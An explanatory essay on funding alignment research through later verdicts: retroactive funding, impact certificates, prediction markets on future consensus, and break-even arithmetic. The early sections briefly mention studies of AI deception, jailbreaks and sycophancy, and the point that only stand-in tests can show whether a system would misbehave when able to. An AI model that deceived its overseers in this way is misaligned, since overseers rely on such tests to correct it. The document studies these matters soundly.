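# Deferred and retroactive evaluation of research: can later judges reward alignment work?

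## Why judge alignment research years after it is done?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than today's. Deferred evaluation means leaving the judgement of research to people who will look back on it years later, and using their likely verdict to help decide who gets money or credit now. Economists, philanthropists and software developers have proposed several ways to do this. Under some proposals, funders would pay only for finished work. Under others, people could trade claims to the credit for it, or trade in markets that forecast what the later judges will conclude. Most of these proposals began outside AI, in academic science, charity and open-source software. They are relevant to alignment because a researcher can publish a method and show that it works on every model available to her, and still not know whether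 it does what she designed it to do.

### The missing test

Alignment researchers can test a method on existing models, but the method is meant to work on later, more capable ones. A structural engineer, by contrast, can test a bridge under load before the public drives on it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how far testing on existing models now goes. They built AI agents on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and sycophancy (going along with what a user already believes). The agents devised training methods, tested them on open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters, and kept those that raised scores on public benchmarks. The researchers then tested the best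 methods more rigorously. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the unmodified model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large and, with few exceptions, to simulated conversations in which an auditing tool tries to provoke misbehaviour.

That is good evidence about known failures in models that people can already inspect, and Chen and colleagues do not claim more. They used benchmarks as proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, and these could become dangerous in more capable models. Others may appear only when an agent works on something for days.

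More benchmarks would narrow this gap but not close it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why. Researchers who want to make a model more capable train it, measure it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely do the same, because they would have to put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They instead measure stand-ins, such as answers to honesty tests or signals inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal about how the system would behave in that position.

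Scientists in every field sometimes accept ideas that turn out to be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop it. Physics could recover because the mistake did little damage and physicists kept running new experiments. By contrast, a mistaken belief that a powerful AI system is safe might be discovered only after the system has been deployed. Bowkis and colleagues also include allocating resources between research directions among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the problem affects funders as much as scientists.

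People disagree about how much today's tests reveal about later systems. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives the pessimists' view that a method which works on AIs weak enough to fool has passed its tests only before the danger begins, but has to work afterwards. Newtonian mechanics also made superb predictions, but it would mislead anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that theoretical models and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) also provide only indirect evidence about superintelligent systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the narrower point that the misaligned behaviour developers have met so far is the easy kind, because people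 can readily verify that it is misaligned.

The contrary view is that capability rises gradually. If so, each new generation of models tests the methods developed on the previous one, and a record of which methods kept working is evidence about which will work on the next. Deferred evaluation depends on this being at least partly true. A judge in 2036 could see how a method from 2026 had performed on ten years of new models, so her verdict would be better informed than any a reviewer can give today. It would still not be final, because she could not see how the method would perform on the models of 2046.

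### What a grant committee can know

An ordinary grant funds a proposal before anyone knows how the research will turn out. A large recent example is AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, a shortlist of 101, a first cohort of 60 projects and total funding of £27 million. About one application in thirteen succeeded. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was £450,000 if the whole sum went to those 60 projects. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, according to the copy of its statement on Granted AI, a grants website.

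AISI's *How to apply* lists the committee's five criteria. Reviewers considered whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something others could use, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. All five concern a plan or the people behind it. The published timetable allowed one week from the first-stage application deadline to the first-stage outcomes, and eight to ten weeks from that deadline to the final decisions.

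AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, against milestone reports, and at the end its staff review a final report to see whether the project met the agreed outcomes. This protects the funder if the work is never done, but not if it is done on schedule and turns out to be worthless. In one of the 60 projects, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, in the hope of making it easier to steer models towards safer outcomes. A final report can show whether the procedure speeds up training on the models they try, but not whether developers will one day use it to make a far more capable system safer.

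A committee that decides in November can consider only what exists in November, so this is not a fault in AISI's procedure. One reason AISI gives for the programme is that methods that work for today's models may not work for future ones. Grants also have an advantage over any later reward because they pay salaries during the work. But the programme has no step at which anyone reassesses the 60 projects years later and attaches consequences to the results. AISI had promised to open a second round in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

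### Judging before and judging after

The committee judged ex ante, using only what it could know beforehand. An ex post judgement comes afterwards and rests on what happened. In *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued for moving from ex ante to ex post judgement because "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." He had in mind public goods such as open-source software, which many people use and few pay for.

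To illustrate the principle with invented numbers, suppose a project costs £200,000 and has some chance of producing a method worth £4 million to the funder. If the chance is 10 per cent, the project's expected value is £400,000 and the funder should pay for it. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected value is £80,000 and the funder should decline. Two competent reviewers can differ by that much in good faith, and nothing they can observe at the time will show who is right. Ten years later, a judge has to find out whether developers adopted the method and whether it kept working, but she no longer has to estimate its chance of success.

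A later judge's questions can be hard too. Buterin conceded that people often disagree even about past usefulness, and claimed only that a vote can settle such disagreements reasonably well. He was writing about projects whose users can often tell fairly soon whether they rely on them. The evidence for a safety method may be less clear, because when a disaster doesn't happen, there is little to show what prevented it.

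Academic science does reward work after the fact, through reputation, but slowly and incompletely. Long before Buterin, the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) that academics are rewarded mainly for telling a good story, because publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think at the time. His example was Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Contemporaries thought it impossible. Wegener died in 1930, and geologists began to take the theory seriously only in the 1960s, too late to benefit him. Their change of mind also did nothing for colleagues who, Hanson supposed, had found the theory plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers.

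Anyone who wants a later verdict to do better than that has to decide who judges, when they judge, and how the expected verdict affects research today. Buterin proposed starting with about 20 to 50 hand-picked contributors who were technically skilled and had been involved for a long time, while Hanson imagined an official body of geologists judging a century after Wegener. The date can be a fixed number of years away, or it can depend on an event such as the arrival of a model with some stated capability. The expected verdict may bring in money today if an investor covers a researcher's costs in return for a share of the later payment. It may affect a scientist's standing if that comes to depend on which claims she backed and how they turned out. It may also be forecast, giving a grant committee a rating to read beside the proposal.

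These choices are largely independent. The same panel, meeting in the same year, could award money or only settle bets. In every version, later judging influences what researchers work on only if they expect it. A prize that comes as a complete surprise has no effect on what the winner chose to work on ten years earlier.

### Terms

The terms below recur throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
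|---|---|---|
| Later verdict | An assessment of a piece of research made years after it was finished, by judges who can see what came of it | Parents judge a school by how its pupils are doing at thirty |
| Ex ante and ex post | Judged beforehand, on what people could know then; judged afterwards, on what happened | Taking an umbrella was sensible given the forecast, and useless given the sunshine |
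| Retroactive funding | Paying for work after it is done, according to the value it turned out to have | A village rewards the neighbour who cleared the snow, once everyone has used the path |
| Retro funder | The person or body that pays for finished work in a retroactive scheme | The village council that hands over the money |
| Impact certificate | A tradable claim to the credit for a piece of work, which a retro funder may later buy | A volunteer who restored a footpath sells the right to appear on its plaque |
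| Prediction market | A market in contracts that pay according to a future event, so that the price serves as a forecast | Colleagues trade slips that pay £1 if the new office opens by June; a price of 70p implies a chance of about 70 per cent |
| Conditional market | A prediction market that cancels and refunds all trades unless a stated condition is met | Friends bet on who will win Saturday's match, and take back their stakes if rain stops play |
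| Random audit | Evaluating only a randomly drawn share of works, while forecasts cover all of them | Pupils estimate their marks for ten essays, and the teacher grades one drawn by lot |
| Break-even condition | The chance of success times the later payment must cover the cost of the work plus the investor's required return over the wait | A restorer who succeeds with half the old cars she buys must sell each success for more than twice what she spends per car |

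### Where the idea came from

Present schemes draw on three lines of work. The first is Hanson's. In *Idea Futures* (1996), he recalls thinking of markets on disputed scientific questions in the autumn of 1988 and later finding that others had already published similar ideas. He presented his proposal in 1990 and published a journal version, *Could gambling save science?*, in 1995. As a precedent he cited a challenge from about 1651, in which outsiders to the medical establishment offered to bet 300 florins on a trial of their cures against those of the standard physicians. His later blog post *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* suggested betting on what academics will agree on in a century or two, on condition that they agree on anything by then. The second line began in philanthropy. *Certificates of impact* (Paul Christiano, 2014) proposed that people who do good works issue certificates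 for them and sell the certificates. The reference entry *Certificate of impact* says that, under his model, the buyer may then claim credit for the project's impact. The third line came from Ethereum, where Jinglan Wang and colleagues (2021) published the post that contains Buterin's principle. Their company, Optimism, runs a network built on Ethereum. According to *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), it divided $1 million among 58 projects that October for work already done. Andy Matuschak's notes, in *Retroactive public goods funding*, point to an essay that credits Lewis Carroll with inventing the idea in 1894.

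### What a scheme for alignment would need

None of these people designed their scheme for research that can only be decisively tested on systems nobody has built. For such research, a scheme needs a judge who still exists when the test becomes possible and who can judge the work better than a reviewer could have at the start. People acting today must be able to predict the verdict for it to guide them, and whoever promised to pay must do so. The prospect of payment also must not encourage harm by making it profitable to gamble on projects that could turn out either very well or very badly.

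## How does a promise to pay later fund work now?

A researcher whose reward depends on a later verdict still needs a salary and computing time while she works. In several of the proposals, an investor pays these costs in exchange for a share of the later payment, and loses the investment if the retro funder decides the work was worth nothing. Venture capitalists finance startups in much the same way.

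### From proposal to payment

In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs ACX Grants, imagines a plan to end malaria in Senegal that would cost $1 million and bring benefits worth $5 million if it worked. The founder sells 10,000 shares in the project at $100 each to investors who understand biotechnology. She succeeds in ending malaria there, and a foundation that values the result at $5 million buys the shares at $500 each. If the project had failed, the foundation would have paid nothing and the investors would have lost their $1 million. The foundation only has to recognise success, which Alexander, like Buterin, considers easier than predicting it. His examples are penicillin, which obviously worked, and flying cars, which obviously didn't.

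Small investors face a further risk, because a project that needs $1 million may achieve nothing with $400,000. Alexander therefore favours an assurance contract, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, under which investors pay only if their pledges together reach the full sum. He also lists the option of selling separate shares in separate plans, though he notes that this is more complicated. Suppose investors put $1 million into the Senegal project and others then put $9 million into extending it across West Africa, all for the same kind of share. If the Senegal project produces its $5 million and the extension produces nothing, the original investors, who own a tenth of the shares, receive $500,000 and lose half their money even though they judged correctly. A research group that sold shares in its whole programme would expose the backers of its best method to the same loss.

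Investors also need a rough idea of what the retro funder will pay. A fund could publish a price list, such as $1,000 for every life saved, but this works only where people can count the results. For alignment research, Alexander imagines a looser list, in which the fund pays $500,000 for an insight comparable to important earlier ones that it names, and $100,000 for a minor one. A fund could instead take a list of past grants and publish what it would have paid for each. Once the fund has valued a finished project, it can negotiate with each shareholder or, as Buterin suggested, make a standing offer to buy any share at that valuation.

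### What the investor buys

Christiano's version has no separate class of retro funders. Anyone who does something good can declare that she owns the certificate for it, and people who accept the system treat owning it as equivalent to having done the deed. They should therefore be indifferent between spending $100 on a good deed and paying someone else $100 for the certificate of an equally good one. Each buyer judges the value for herself. A certificate counts only if the person who did the work issued it and no other certificate covers the same work. Christiano suggested a university could employ researchers in return for some of their certificates and sell these to philanthropists, who would not need to predict what the research would produce.

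Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Losing a certificate*, treat selling a certificate as equivalent to undoing the good deed. On that accounting, a seller comes out ahead only if the price would let her do at least as much good again. They add that in some sense a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, should always take the money, but that a very low offer may be a sign that she should hand it back. According to *Certificate of impact*, the seller must also acknowledge that she has sold the project's impact.

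In Optimism's proposal, a single body called the "results oracle" promises to reward projects that it judges to have delivered value. Buterin and his colleagues did not specify exactly how it would pay. In a simple version, experts choose the most important projects and the oracle divides its money among them according to a fixed table. In another, each project has its own tokens, and a smart contract (a program that runs automatically on a blockchain) offers to buy them at a minimum price. A token's price then serves as a forecast of what the oracle will award. The oracle can reward the same project more than once, and other funders can add to the reward.

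A team that needs money now can sell its tokens to people who expect a later award. But judges may also be tempted to trade the tokens. Buterin, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Optimism*, warned that judges who have agreed how to vote could buy a project's tokens before they announce the decision. Judges could also buy a project's tokens early, knowing they will judge it, and then vote for it whatever its merits. He wanted to reduce the danger by appointing more judges, so that each has less power and someone is more likely to expose a conspiracy. Companies rely more on background checks and punishment, which are harder to apply to people who trade anonymously.

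Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes an auction on a charitable funding website. Each bidder names a sum to invest and a valuation, which is the highest price for the whole project at which she would buy shares. On the closing date, Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until they cover all the shares, and every successful bidder buys at the lowest accepted valuation. For example, a project might need at least $5,000 and attract four bids: $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. At a valuation of $8,000, the first two bids would buy only half of the project. At $6,000, the first three buy all of it, so those three bidders pay $6,000 in total and the fourth gets nothing. If the bids add up to less than the minimum, nobody pays.

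In Manifund's example of the later sale, an investor puts $3,000 into a pandemic-forecasting project at a valuation of $6,000, which gives him half of it. Three months later the forecasts prove useful, a foundation values the project at $18,000, and he sells his half for $9,000. For legal reasons, he can use the $6,000 profit only for donations to charity. The lawyer Alexander consulted considered impact certificates to be unregistered securities, which sellers in the United States can legally offer to accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than $200,000 a year.

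### The break-even condition

Whether an investor takes part depends on a short calculation. Let C be the cost of the work, p the chance that the retro funder pays, V the payment in that case and T the wait in years. Let r be the yearly return that the investor requires, which reflects what she could earn elsewhere and some compensation for risk. If she put C into an alternative that earned r, it would grow to C × (1 + r)^T by the time of the verdict. If she buys the whole project instead, she receives V with probability p and otherwise nothing, so her expected payment is p × V. She will fund the project only if

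p × V ≥ C × (1 + r)^T

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of a favourable verdict, which would earn it $1 million. The expected payment is $200,000, twice the cost, but an investor may still decline to fund it.

| Wait | Required yearly return | Investor needs to expect | Expected payment | Outcome | Smallest payment for success that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
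| 5 years | 10% | $161,051 | $200,000 | Funded | $805,255 |
| 10 years | 10% | $259,374 | $200,000 | Not funded | $1,296,871 |
| 5 years | 30% | $371,293 | $200,000 | Not funded | $1,856,465 |

An investor who requires a 10 per cent return can wait at most about seven years and three months, while one who requires 30 per cent can wait a little over two and a half years. In the five-year case at 10 per cent, an investor would cover the full $100,000 in exchange for about 81 per cent of the shares, and the researcher could keep the rest.

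The chance p depends on whether the retro funder pays as well as whether the work succeeds. If the work has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and the funder has only an 80 per cent chance of still existing and keeping its promise, p falls to 16 per cent. The expected payment is then $160,000, which is $1,051 too little even in the most favourable row of the table.

V may also be uncertain because it can depend on how much other investors put in. Alexander considers a fund that commits $1 million to a round. Investors break even on average if they buy $1 million of shares, but they get back an average of ten cents on the dollar if latecomers buy another $9 million. A fund can prevent this by capping the number of shares or by promising to buy every project that proves good enough, but that promise requires a fund much larger than the market.

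People who have already set money aside for charity may accept a lower return, r, than a venture capital firm would. This matters on a site where investors can only give their profits away. However, they could still invest the money elsewhere and donate more later.

### When a promise beats a grant

The break-even condition shows when an investor will take part, but a funder also needs a reason to prefer the arrangement to a grant. *Why impact certs might be really good* argues that the arrangement helps by separating the people who take risks from the people who buy impact. In Alexander's hypothetical example, many malaria projects cost $1 million each, and a quarter of them succeed. A foundation that chooses among them no better than chance will spend an average of $4 million on grants for each success. An investor who can pick winners half the time will spend an average of $2 million.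 If the foundation buys each success from her for between $2 million and $4 million, both gain.

That range ignores the wait. Let q be the share of the foundation's own grants that succeed, and suppose that its money earns g a year until it has to pay. A success costs it C ÷ q through grants. An investor who succeeds with probability p will accept C × (1 + r)^T ÷ p, and the foundation can set aside less than that today because the money grows in the meantime. The promise is therefore cheaper than grants when

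p ÷ q > ((1 + r) ÷ (1 + g))^T

If the investor requires a return of 10 per cent a year and the foundation earns 5 per cent, she must be 1.26 times as good as the foundation at choosing projects to justify a five-year wait, and 1.59 times as good to justify a ten-year wait. If she requires 30 per cent, she must be 2.9 times as good to justify a five-year wait. The investor in Alexander's example is twice as good, so the foundation should deal with her in the first two cases and make grants in the third.

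An investor is unlikely to have such an advantage where everyone already knows what will happen. If a charity has carried out the same programme successfully ten times, she might put its chance next time at 99.5 per cent and a foundation at 99 per cent, which leaves almost nothing to compensate her for waiting. With a newcomer, she might see a 20 per cent chance where the foundation sees 10 per cent, perhaps because she has worked with him. She may also spend less on finding projects, because a foundation can spend as much on checking a small project's applicant as on the grant, while an investor who already knows him avoids that expense. If checking doubles the foundation's cost per project, it has the same effect in the formula as doubling the investor's advantage in choosing.

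Investors can also bear risk better than researchers. The *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* imagines a young developer with a 50 per cent chance of a retroactive reward and a 30 per cent chance of success by some other route, such as a good job offer. If the two are independent, she has a 35 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, which matters much more to her than the 15 per cent chance of getting both. The *Review* therefore cautiously favours giving some priority to projects that have not found other money. An investor with small stakes in many projects can consider only the average payoff.

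Alignment research is more like the newcomer than the established charity, because nobody yet has a record of making highly capable systems safe. An investor could therefore know more than the funder. But the wait for payment is likely to be long, so she would have to know much more for the investment to be worthwhile.

Economists have studied the same choice for inventions. Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know things that the paying authority does not. Under a contract, which resembles a grant, the authority pays for the work and can decide how many teams attempt it. A prize uses what researchers know about their own chances, because only those who expect to succeed will try. It can also attract too many of them, since each entrant ignores how much she lowers the others' chances. Investors crowd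 into Alexander's $1 million fund for the same reason. With a patent, the market sets the reward, so the authority need not know what the invention is worth, but the owner can charge a monopoly price that limits its use.

Patents fit alignment badly because a funder wants every developer to adopt a good safety method, and most of the people it protects would never buy it. Economists have looked for ways to reward inventors without giving them a monopoly. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Michael Kremer proposed that governments auction patents to discover their value, then buy most of them at a mark-up and release them to the public. A few patents, chosen at random, would be sold to the highest bidders, so that everyone had a reason to bid honestly. In *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (2001), Steven Shavell and Tanguy van Ypersele argued that offering inventors a choice between a patent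 and a government reward would be better than offering patents alone. An impact market has no customers whose bids could reveal a method's value, so it depends on the retro funder's assessment.

Without investors, retroactive funding is simply a prize. Alexander expects that such a prize would at best encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Investors could, however, hold company shares instead of certificates. Manifund's later account, *What happened to impact markets?*, concludes that small trials were not worth the complication and recommends that many founders set up ordinary companies. Early funders would buy shares, whose ownership company law already covers, and large funders would later pay the company prizes for good work.

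### Who keeps the surplus?

A foundation that pays $1 million for work worth $5 million gains $4 million. If it pays the full $5 million after the fact, it gains nothing, and the $4 million goes to someone else. Alexander points out that when everyone can see that a project is good, the first investors can buy shares at $100 and resell them at $499 without contributing any judgement. If researchers keep their shares, they collect the difference themselves. He mentions an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary engineer's six-figure salary, though large foundations might value her work at $10 million a year. Paying her what her work is worth could raise the cost more than tenfold without producing any more research.

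Christiano had conceded much of this. In his system, the price of a certificate settles at the cost of the most expensive work buyers still want, so anyone who can do the same good more cheaply keeps the difference. Buyers of cosmology certificates might even pay physicists for work they were going to do anyway. He accepted this because he guessed that many cheap opportunities were going unused. A commenter under *What happened to impact markets?* was less hopeful and expected that most of the work such a market rewards would have happened without it.

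For a market that opened on Manifund in 2024, Alexander suggested a rule that would keep retro funders' costs the same as if they gave grants. Suppose a fund would give $20,000 to a proposed AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50 per cent chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference instead and it goes well, the fund buys the certificate for $40,000. Over many projects, the fund spends the same per success as it would have on grants.

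An investor who agrees with the fund about the odds pays $20,000 and expects to get $20,000 back, so she expects no return for waiting. To earn 10 per cent a year, she needs a project whose real chance of success is 55 per cent if the payout comes after one year, or 80.5 per cent if it comes after five.

The rule fails completely for projects the fund would have refused. Suppose a project costs $10,000, and the fund sees a 1 per cent chance that it will produce something worth $100,000. The expected value is $1,000, so the fund declines. A better-informed investor pays for the work, and it succeeds. If the fund divides the cost by its own 1 per cent estimate, it owes her $1 million, ten times what the result is worth. If it uses her estimate instead, she can gain by claiming that she had thought success unlikely. If it pays the full $100,000, it again keeps no surplus.

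Defenders of full payment can answer that the fund loses nothing if it gets the first chance to support each project with an ordinary grant. ACX Grants used this order in 2024, making ordinary grants to some applicants and offering the market to the rest. A fund that rejects a project expects no surplus from it, so it is no worse off if it later pays full value. This holds as long as applicants are candid. Someone with a cheap project that was certain to succeed could submit a deliberately weak proposal, cover the costs herself after the rejection, and later collect the full value. The fund could refuse to pay anyone it suspected of this, but each refusal would make honest investors less confident of being paid.

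The meaning of "full value" also matters for a fund with a limited budget. Suppose its weakest grants achieve 10 units of good per dollar and its average grant achieves 14. If it pays $100 for a finished project that achieved 1,000 units, it does only as well as with its weakest grants, whereas paying about $71 would match its average grant. The fund can therefore keep its usual surplus over its weakest grants by paying at its average rate, if it can estimate that rate.

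Competition between investors could lower the price further. Alexander sketches an auction in which they compete by offering to fund the project for a smaller share. One investor asks for 25 per cent of the shares in return for the $1 million the malaria project needs, and another asks for 21 per cent. If the foundation values the result at $5 million and buys only that 21 per cent, it pays $1.05 million. The founder keeps the other 79 per cent as credit that retro funders have agreed not to buy.

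Those figures apply to a project that is almost certain to succeed. If the investors put its chance at 50 per cent and expected a short wait, they would stop bidding at about 40 per cent of the shares, and the foundation would pay $2 million, the bottom of Alexander's earlier range. The foundation would not need to ask anyone for a probability, because an investor who exaggerated the risk would lose the auction. Alexander calls the design a hack, and it depends on several well-informed bidders and on retro funders who keep their agreement. In Manifund's auction, by contrast, competition raises the valuation, so the researcher can sell fewer shares for the same money and keep more of any later payment. In the design of *retroactive funding with subsidy markets*, money that investors bid beyond what a project can use goes into a common pool, which tops up investors' bids.

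The objection is therefore strongest against paying full value for work that a funder would have supported anyway, which a grant could fund more cheaply. It is much weaker when the funder would have declined to fund the work, because the work might not exist without the investor.

### Who owns the credit?

A researcher who sells a certificate for a whole project also sells other people's contributions, so the buyer may want to know exactly what the certificate covers. In the fullest version, all the credit passes to the buyer, so someone who buys a malaria certificate can say that she cured malaria and the scientist no longer can. Alexander doubts that this would work, because much of the credit for a discovery is evidence about the person who made it. Harvard would not appoint the certificate's owner to chair its biology department, and the public would resent a billionaire who claimed to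 have built a water pump that a child in Kenya built.

A project could sell only the credit for funding it and leave the rest with the people who did the work. According to *Will “impact certificates” value only impact?*, if the patron's part is 20 per cent of a project's total impact, buyers could make the project happen for a fifth of the price, which should attract more buyers. The earlier convention allowed patrons to buy up to 50 per cent. A certificate for only the funding credit is more useful to grant-makers than to researchers, because its price reflects the value of the patron's contribution, not the whole project.

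Dividing the credit among researchers is harder. For example, a theorist and an engineer might together develop a method that a later panel values at $1 million. If neither could have succeeded without the other, the full $1 million depended on each of them, so a fund that paid each for the difference she made would pay $2 million. If the project had two engineers but needed only one of them, whichever one it was, the same rule would pay the theorist $1 million and the engineers nothing.

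The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both results. It gives each person the average amount her arrival adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. The theorist and two engineers can join in six orders. The theorist's arrival completes a working team in four of them, and each engineer's in one. The theorist therefore receives about $667,000 and each engineer about $167,000, and the payments add up to $1 million.

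For a real paper, nobody knows what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved, so the authors would have to negotiate a split before selling any shares, as company founders do. Their agreement would not bind anyone else. An alignment method may rely on a published idea, an open model or a measuring tool whose creators have sold their own certificates. If two certificates cover the same benefit, a retro funder may pay for it twice, and buyers who foresee the dispute will offer less for both. A grant committee avoids this problem because it pays for people's time and equipment, regardless of their share of the eventual result.

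## How can a prediction market grade research by a later verdict?

Traders in a prediction market can buy contracts that pay out according to what judges eventually say about a piece of research. A grant committee can consult today's price, and nobody has to buy the project or divide the credit for it. The market pays the researcher nothing unless she trades in it, but she benefits if committees, universities and journals take the price seriously. Hanson has proposed several such markets since 1990, which differ mainly in the question he would put to the judges.

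### Betting on a claim

In Hanson's 1990 design, a bank takes $10 and issues two coupons. One pays $10 if a stated claim turns out to be true, and the other pays $10 if it is false. The bank takes no risk because it has to honour only one of them. People can sell whichever coupon they don't want, and if the first sells for $3.20, that price implies a 32 per cent chance that the claim is true. A judging organisation agrees beforehand to rule on the claim and can give a partial verdict. If it finds the claim 98 per cent valid, the first coupon pays $9.80 and the second pays 20 cents.

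Under this system, Wegener could have offered a small bet on continental drift at odds of one to four, in effect claiming at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave that estimate unchallenged. Colleagues who privately agreed could have bet on the theory too, and Wegener or his children could have sold their coupons at a profit as the evidence came in.

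The market could also pay for research. Hanson imagined a foundation that wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle, and spends millions subsidising bets on it. The price implies about a 4 per cent chance that the mass is above a certain level. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a three-year measurement and concludes that the chance is at most 0.1 per cent. It quietly bets against a high mass, then publishes its result and tries to convince everyone else. When the price falls to 0.7 per cent, it begins to sell its bets, and it makes $400,000. The foundation does not have to choose a laboratory or a method. Because the laboratory can sell once other people have changed their minds, it does not have to wait for the judges.

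In this story the laboratory profits only because it hides its result until it has placed its bets. A reader of *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* objected that bets on a future consensus encourage researchers to keep their data secret and to publish false results. The secrecy has a limit, since a laboratory that wants to sell its bets early has to publish eventually. Even so, a few months' delay could do harm if the result showed that developers were relying on a faulty safety method. False results are harder to limit, because a dishonest laboratory could place its bets, publish a misleading result and sell before anyone had tried to reproduce it.

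### Waiting for a consensus

Anyone can settle a bet on the neutrino's mass by looking up a measurement, but a funder usually cares about such a number because it bears on a larger question. Hanson sees a trade-off between specific and abstract questions. Specific questions leave a corrupt judge little room for interpretation, but a subsidy for bets on one experiment goes mostly to the people who run it. Bets on an abstract question let everyone choose how to investigate it.

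In his second design, traders therefore bet on what academics will think, in a century or two, of a claim stated in plain abstract language. If academics have reached no strong consensus by then, the market cancels the bets. Hanson thinks cancellation helps the funder, because money spent investigating a question that nobody could settle in a hundred years was probably wasted. A subsidy that pays out only when a consensus forms therefore goes to questions that people could answer.

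The subsidy can still reach small experiments. Suppose traders are betting on whether today's methods for detecting deception in AI systems will work on much more capable systems, and a separate market covers whether one such method will pass a particular test next year. If the two prices are inconsistent, a trader can profit by correcting them, and she may pay for information about the test because it will help her bet on the larger question.

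However, the price reflects only how likely a consensus is to favour the claim if one forms. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a consensus will form, and a 90 per cent chance that it will favour the claim if it does. The market price will be 90 cents on the dollar, although the chance that experts will agree on the claim is only 27 per cent. To estimate that second figure, a funder would also need a market on whether a consensus will form.

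### Ranking works and their authors

A verdict on a claim is also a poor measure of a particular paper's value, because a true claim can be trivial and a mistaken paper can start a useful line of work. Hanson had another reason to change the question: nobody seemed to want the answers to his earlier ones. In *Conquest and Liberation of Academia*, he recalls showing, with others, that polls and prediction markets could predict which papers would fail to replicate. They asked journal editors to declare publicly that they would consider such forecasts when choosing papers, and every journal refused. Hanson concluded that academics and their patrons care more about prestige than accuracy, so his later designs offer them a better measure of prestige.

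*How To Fund Prestige Science* proposes giving each scientific paper a small chance of being thoroughly evaluated in, say, 30 years. Historians would rank each selected paper against others of its time. They would consider whether its topic was important, whether its claims were true and new, and how good its arguments were. They would also consider how much influence it had and how much it could have had if more people had read it. A contract on the paper would pay according to its rank. Traders who didn't want to wait 30 years could sell their contracts, as holders of 30-year bonds do.

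*Intellectual Prestige Futures* extends the idea to people. Hanson suggests that a contract's payment should rise more steeply near the top ranks, because the best researchers may be worth far more than those just below them. For example, a contract might pay $100 for a researcher in the top 1 per cent, $10 for one in the rest of the top tenth and $1 for anyone else. A contract on a reliable researcher who is certain to finish in the top tenth but below the top 1 per cent is worth $10. A contract on an erratic one with a 20 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent, and otherwise no chance of reaching the top tenth, is worth $20.80. An ordinary committee might prefer the reliable researcher, whose typical result is better.

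Hanson would ask the historians how influential a scholar would have been if people had been fairer in choosing whom to listen to. He means this to correct for academic politics, and it would let a neglected paper rank above a famous one. Influence in the wrong direction could count against a scholar. But the question is hypothetical, so historians cannot answer it by counting citations and have to judge what would have happened if more people had read the work.

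The historians might also be too generous to everyone. Hanson's *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, which is closer to a business proposal, deals with this by giving them a fixed total of attention to redistribute, so they could raise one work only by lowering others. The scheme would measure how much attention each submitted work received, for example from its place of publication and its citations. The historians would then reallocate that attention in the way that would have sped up intellectual progress most. The customers would be authors who think the world should have listened to them, and each would pay a small fee for a chance of vindication.

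A reader doubted that later judges would be fairer. He asked whether an American loyalist who argued against leaving Britain in the late 1700s would get a better hearing today than he got then, since later generations admire the winners of a dispute. Later judges could likewise favor a safety method that every major developer adopted over a better one that nobody tried.

Hanson argues for waiting because later judges will know which lines of thought proved fruitful, and may have better tools for tracing how one idea led to another. He doesn't assume they will be wiser, and he accepts that they will know less about our world than we do. They will also have more money to spend on each evaluation. An untaxed $1 investment would grow to about $1 million in 204 years at 7 per cent a year, which he gives as the average return after inflation on large American company shares from 1871 to 2021.

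The fund can spend more on each evaluation if it pays for only a few. Hanson suggests that historians might evaluate a random 1 per cent of works. If each author pays $10 towards evaluation, the fund collects $1,000 for each work that the historians will evaluate, and this money grows until they do.

| Yearly return after inflation | Wait | What $1 becomes | Budget for each evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
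| 7% | 10 years | $1.97 | $1,967 |
| 7% | 30 years | $7.61 | $7,612 |
| 3% | 100 years | $19.22 | $19,219 |
| 6% | 100 years | $339 | $339,302 |
| 7% | 204 years | about $987,000 | about $987 million |

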